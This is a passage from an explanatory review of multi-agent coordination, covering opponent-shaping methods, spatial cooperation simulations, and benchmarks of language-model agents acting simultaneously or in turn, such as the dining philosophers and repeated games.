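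LOLA requires the other agent's parameters, or an estimate of them, which is a demanding assumption. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins, and each harms the other by taking coins of the other's colour. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. When they estimated the parameters from observed behaviour, the figure was about 60%.

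LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when both agents use LOLA. According to *COLA* (2022), this can make LOLA agents "arrogant", meaning that each expects to shape the other without adapting in return, and they may move away from a stable solution. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes the failure to agents that push ahead expecting a response that does not come.

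### Shaping without seeing inside the other agent

Later methods need less information or look further ahead. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the advantage an agent uses to judge its actions. This term is the other agent's advantage from the current action, multiplied by a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. An agent that has recently done better than expected therefore favours actions that help the other agent, and one that has done worse favours actions that harm the other agent. The method works with more than two agents and with continuous actions.

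In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-written update with one that a neural network learns. After each match, the network updates the agent's policy using the agent's own experience and payoff table. It has no access to the other agent's policy, parameters or rewards. The researchers trained the network over "lifetimes" of 100 matches, 40% of them against a copy of itself, 40% against a naive learner, and the rest against agents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. In a tournament covering four repeated games and the Coin Game, the learned rule had the highest average score, even though some rivals had access to their opponents' policies or parameters.

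It also ranked first when playing against itself, partly because Lee and colleagues trained it with shared payoffs. In training matches between two copies, each received the average of both payoffs, which removes the temptation to defect. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence that selfish learners discover cooperation by shaping each other.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents without such shared credit or a special shaping rule. Each agent was a sequence model, a network that reads the whole history of a game before choosing its next action. It played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn memory-one strategy. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work this out during play. The learning agents came to cooperate.

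The agents defected when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from training or told each agent whom it was facing. The explanation involves two speeds of learning. An agent adapts quickly to its opponent within a game, while its parameters stay fixed, and training changes those parameters slowly between games. Quick adaptation makes an agent vulnerable to extortionate strategies like those that Press and Dyson discovered, which its opponents learn through the slower training. When the researchers froze a quick adapter and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to take the larger share. When two such extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The same agent can therefore be a follower within a game and a leader between games.

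### Cells that copy their neighbours

In a large population, update order can determine whether cooperation survives. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated cooperators and defectors on a grid, where each cell played a social dilemma with its eight neighbours and itself. Against a cooperator, a cooperator earned 1 and a defector earned *b*. Against a defector, both earned nothing. All cells then simultaneously copied the highest scorer in their neighbourhood. When *b* was between 1.8 and 2, cooperators and defectors coexisted in constantly shifting patterns.

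Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, simulated the same kind of grid but updated the cells one at a time. Cooperation collapsed, and they concluded that the original result depended on the artificial assumption that every cell changes at once.

Whether cells update together or one at a time affects what happens along a straight border between cooperators and defectors. Suppose *b* is 1.85. Each defector on the border touches three cooperators and scores 5.55, while each cooperator on the border scores 6. If all cells update together, the front row of defectors switches to cooperation and the border advances. If only one of them switches, the defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators and score 7.4. Their highest-scoring cooperating neighbor scores 7, so they keep defecting, and the cell that switched will change back on its next turn.

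Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperation also survives one-at-a-time updating over a range of payoffs. The border example fits their reply when *b* is 1.5. The defectors beside the first cell to switch score only 6 against the cooperators' 7, so they switch too and the border keeps advancing. As Nowak and colleagues argued, cooperation on a grid does not need a shared clock in general, although Huberman and Glance were right that it needed one at high temptation.

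Whether simultaneous or one-at-a-time updating is more realistic depends on the population. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* compares both, using simultaneous updates for populations where each generation replaces the last all at once and one-at-a-time updates where generations overlap.

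## Do language-model agents coordinate better when they act in turn?

The learners in earlier sections changed their value estimates or parameters as they played. A language-model agent has usually been trained on vast amounts of text before the game, and its parameters stay fixed during play. Before each move, a program sends it a prompt with the rules, the history so far and a request for an action. The agent can adapt only to what the prompt contains, and researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning. Such agents move in turn if a later agent's prompt includes an earlier agent's current choice.

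The agents are often copies of one model with nearly identical prompts, so they tend to make the same choice at the same time. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that this helps copies in games where they need to choose the same action, including the stag hunt. It hurts them when they need to choose different actions.

### Five philosophers and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on a problem of this kind, which Edsger Dijkstra described in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. At every step, a philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. A philosopher with both forks eats at the end of the step and then puts them down. An episode lasts up to 30 steps. The prompt asks the agents to avoid deadlock, maximise the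 group's meals and share them fairly, so no agent has a reason to defect.

Suppose all five act at once and each takes its left fork. Each then needs a second fork that a neighbour holds, which is a deadlock. Nothing changes if they all wait, and if they all put their forks down and take the left one again, they return to the same position.

If the philosophers act in turn, with each one's right-hand neighbour going next, the first four each see two free forks and take the left one. The fifth sees that its right fork is taken. If it waits, the fourth can take a second fork on its next turn and eat. If the fifth takes its left fork anyway, the table deadlocks as before. Acting in turn breaks the symmetry by giving the agents different information, but they still have to use that information to avoid deadlock.

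| Player | Episodes per mode | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, in turn | Meals per step, simultaneous | Meals per step, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% | 0.446 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% | 0.455 | 0.078 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% | 0.437 | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 0% | 0.271 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% | 0.146 | 0.057 |
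| Random choices | 30 | 13% | 0% | 0.303 | 0.048 |

*Meals are for the whole table.*

Acting in turn greatly reduced deadlock for Gemini and Llama, and probably for Grok. When the philosophers acted simultaneously, random players deadlocked less often than any of the language models, because random players rarely all make the same choice. However, there were too few episodes to distinguish GPT-5.2's rate from that of the random players.

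Claude deadlocked in 11 of 20 simultaneous episodes and 12 of 20 sequential ones, so there is no sign that taking turns helped or hurt it. In the sequential episodes that failed, about 36% of its actions were waits, compared with about 11% for Gemini. Most of its other actions were attempts to take unavailable forks. No agent put a fork down or ate, so the episodes ran out of time. Grok showed a milder version of the same pattern. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that a prompt discouraging waiting would probably help, but they did not test one.

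### What a deadlock rate of zero leaves out

Every kind of player ate fewer meals per step when acting in turn. The comparison may be unfair, because *DPBench* describes the sequential mode in two ways. In one, all five philosophers act in order within a step, and in the other, only one acts per step. If only one acts, each philosopher has a fifth as many actions. Multiplying the sequential figures by five to correct for this puts GPT-5.2 at 0.575, above its simultaneous result, and Claude at 0.39, below its own.

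The definition of deadlock is also unclear. The stated rule counts an episode as a deadlock if time runs out before every philosopher has eaten a target number of meals. If all five ate at least once in every episode, the average would be at least 5/30, or 0.167, meals per step. All the sequential averages are lower, even for players with no recorded deadlocks, so a deadlock rate of 0% can't mean that everyone ate in every episode.

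A player that never deadlocked in 20 episodes could still have a true deadlock rate of up to about 16%. The two modes also differ because philosophers can reach for the same fork at once only when they act simultaneously, in which case the lower-numbered one gets it. All five models have newer successors, which may behave differently.

### Breaking the symmetry without a schedule

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried several ways to help Gemini, the model that deadlocked most, while keeping its moves simultaneous.

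| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.585 |
| Randomised timing | 0% | 0.275 |
| Fixed grab order | 0% | 0.733 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.272 |

*Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with five philosophers.*

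In a single round of messages, the agents announce their plans at the same time and then act, so they can't negotiate if their plans clash. Three rounds let them revise their plans before acting. The messages were not binding, but the agents did what they had announced about 76% of the time. The messaging required four to five times as many calls to the model.

To randomise timing, the prompt told agents to sometimes wait a turn or two instead of always grabbing a fork immediately. This prevented deadlock, but the group ate less than it did with three rounds of messages or a fixed grab order.

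In the version with a fixed grab order, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, and the one that fails to get it waits with empty hands, so the philosophers can't all end up holding one fork and waiting for another. Of all the simultaneous versions, this one produced the most meals but shared them least equally. The tie-breaking rule may explain the unequal shares. If every agent follows the instruction exactly, two of the five never eat, because a lower-numbered neighbour always wins the fork they need first.

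Engineers can also rule out some deadlocks in the surrounding program. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language for describing a whole workflow, including who sends what to whom and which agent makes each decision. Software turns the description into a separate program for each agent. If a planner decides whether a plan needs review, for example, the software adds a message telling the other agents which branch to follow, so none waits for a review that won't come. Bollig and colleagues proved that such programs can't deadlock over messages, whatever the models write. Agents that don't depend on each other can still work at the same time. The proof does not cover competition for shared resources outside the workflow, or the quality of the models' answers.

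### Seeing a move without knowing what it means

A visible move helps the next agent only if that agent interprets it correctly. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a two-player game in which Alice and Bob share rewards. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off without penalty, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, or end the game for 1 point. If she doesn't end the game, Bob gains 10 points for guessing the animal correctly, loses 10 for guessing wrongly, or gets 0.5 for declining to guess.

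If the players have no agreement about what the light means, Bob is as likely to misread it as to read it correctly, so guessing yields 0 on average. Removing the wall always yields 5. Yet pairs of different models averaged well below 5. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog". Each model's written reasoning described that model's reading as the natural or usual one.

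Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. The share of the time that GPT-5.2 removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%, and it otherwise always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

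Hayler and colleagues improved results by giving both agents the same written principles for coordinating with strangers. The agents then consistently chose the safe 5. Such caution can be a drawback in other games. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that agents with these principles never committed to a division of labour in its tasks, because they rejected any action that relied on an arbitrary convention.

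### Repeated games with mixed motives

Agents that share a reward have no temptation to exploit each other. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) studied games that include this temptation in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They had GPT-4 and four other models of its time play ten-round games with simultaneous moves. Each prompt contained the payoffs and the results of earlier rounds.

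In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 behaved much like grim trigger. When a partner defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, GPT-4 never cooperated again. This is not necessarily a mistake, because defecting is the equilibrium when both players know which round is the last. GPT-4 did cooperate again when told in the prompt that the other player might make mistakes.

GPT-4 did worse in Battle of the Sexes, the older name for Bach or Stravinsky. When both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it got 10 points and the other got 7. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two players' choices matched in only half of the rounds. It earned 50 points over the game, but would have earned 85 if it had alternated in step with the program.

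GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next choice, it did so correctly from the fifth round onwards. When they then had it predict before each of its own choices, it began to alternate in the fifth round and met its partner in 80% of rounds. The moves were still simultaneous, but the prediction gave GPT-4 some of the information it would have had by moving second.

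The prediction step also helped with human partners, who are less regular in their choices than the program. Among 195 people, those who played Battle of the Sexes with a GPT-4 that predicted their move before choosing its own coordinated more often and scored higher than those who played with ordinary GPT-4. The two groups' scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not differ significantly.

Later models vary in how well they coordinate. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate.

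Agents that alternate between actions take turns only if they choose opposite actions in each round. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), most agents that could not send messages switched actions every round. In Snowdrift, a relative of Chicken in which players can take turns giving way, both agents alternated perfectly in 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen agents. But in 88% of those pairs, they cooperated together in one round and defected together in the next. Seeing the partner's current move could break this pattern, but only if the agent responds to it instead of continuing to switch.

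### Contributing to a shared answer in turn

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone, and each would prefer that the others contribute. *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential version in which three small language models answer a question one after another. Each sees any earlier answers before writing its own, and the last answer counts as the group's.

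An agent's reward falls with the cost of producing its answer and rises with the quality of both its own answer and the final one. Every agent loses reward if the final answer falls below a set standard. Liang and colleagues proved that, with suitable settings, backward induction leads every agent to contribute enough for the group to succeed. One condition is that each agent's share of an improvement in the final answer must exceed the highest cost of producing it. The last agent would then gain from doing good work anyway, so the equilibrium depends on the redesigned rewards as well as the turn order.

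The experimental results are consistent with this. For each model, a separate policy learned which settings to use when generating an answer. This scheme raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 79% to 93%, with the same models answering in the same order and each seeing only the previous answer.

Seeing more of the earlier answers helped on some tasks but not others. In the main comparison, agents that saw only the previous answer scored 75% on a test of general knowledge, while agents that saw all earlier answers scored 69%. On programming tasks, seeing all earlier answers worked better (74% compared with 67%). Liang and colleagues did not test their system with agents that saw no earlier answers. They compared it with an existing method whose agents can't see each other, but that method also uses a central coordinator and larger models. The experiments therefore don't show how much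 the group gains from acting in turn.

### Speaking first and appearing first

When language models debate in turn, an early speaker can influence the answers that follow. *When Order Matters* tested groups of one stronger and two weaker models that debated for four rounds and then took a majority vote. Only the opening speaker's first answer was independent. The stronger model had more influence when it spoke first. The group was also less accurate when the stronger model spoke last, but prompting that model to be less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved accuracy.

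An answer's position in the prompt has a separate effect from when the agent speaks. *When Order Matters* describes a 2026 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues had agents write their views independently, then changed only the order in which the prompt listed them. The views listed later had more influence. Speaking early can also increase an agent's influence, because it changes what the other agents go on to write.

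The label on an answer also affects how strongly a model prefers it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) relabelled another agent's answer as the reading model's own previous answer, without changing the text. In three models, this raised the preference for that answer by 0.75 to 1.30 logits, roughly multiplying its odds by two to four.

Speaking first does not always affect the final result. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six orders of three speakers. Attitudes in the early rounds leaned towards the side that spoke first, but this effect had largely disappeared by the closing remarks. In the scheduling talks of *CalBench* (2026), agents that spoke first in a meeting had an average excess cost of 1.84, compared with 1.86 for the others. Speaking order did affect privacy, since the first speaker must propose times before seeing how much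 the others will reveal.

The layout of a prompt can also coordinate agents that don't see each other's moves. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), pairs of agents tried to pick the same name from a list of ten. With five of the models, the agents matched on all of the first twenty attempts, always by picking the first name in the list. When each agent received the list in its own random order, the group took longer to settle on a name.

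Newer models seem less sensitive to the order of options. Shuffling the options lowered coordination in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), but only by 3 to 6 percentage points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. An apparent preference for the first option may also be a preference for its name. When *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) listed option B before option A, the models were still biased toward the letter A.

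These effects complicate any comparison between simultaneous and sequential play, because showing an agent an earlier move also adds a sentence to its prompt. An experimenter could include a sentence of the same length and in the same position in both versions, revealing the partner's current move in the sequential version and saying only that the partner has chosen in the simultaneous one. Randomising the names and order of the options would remove the other cues. None of these studies included such a test on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so they leave open whether language models, like the people in Valencia, cooperate more when they can see that their partner has already cooperated.
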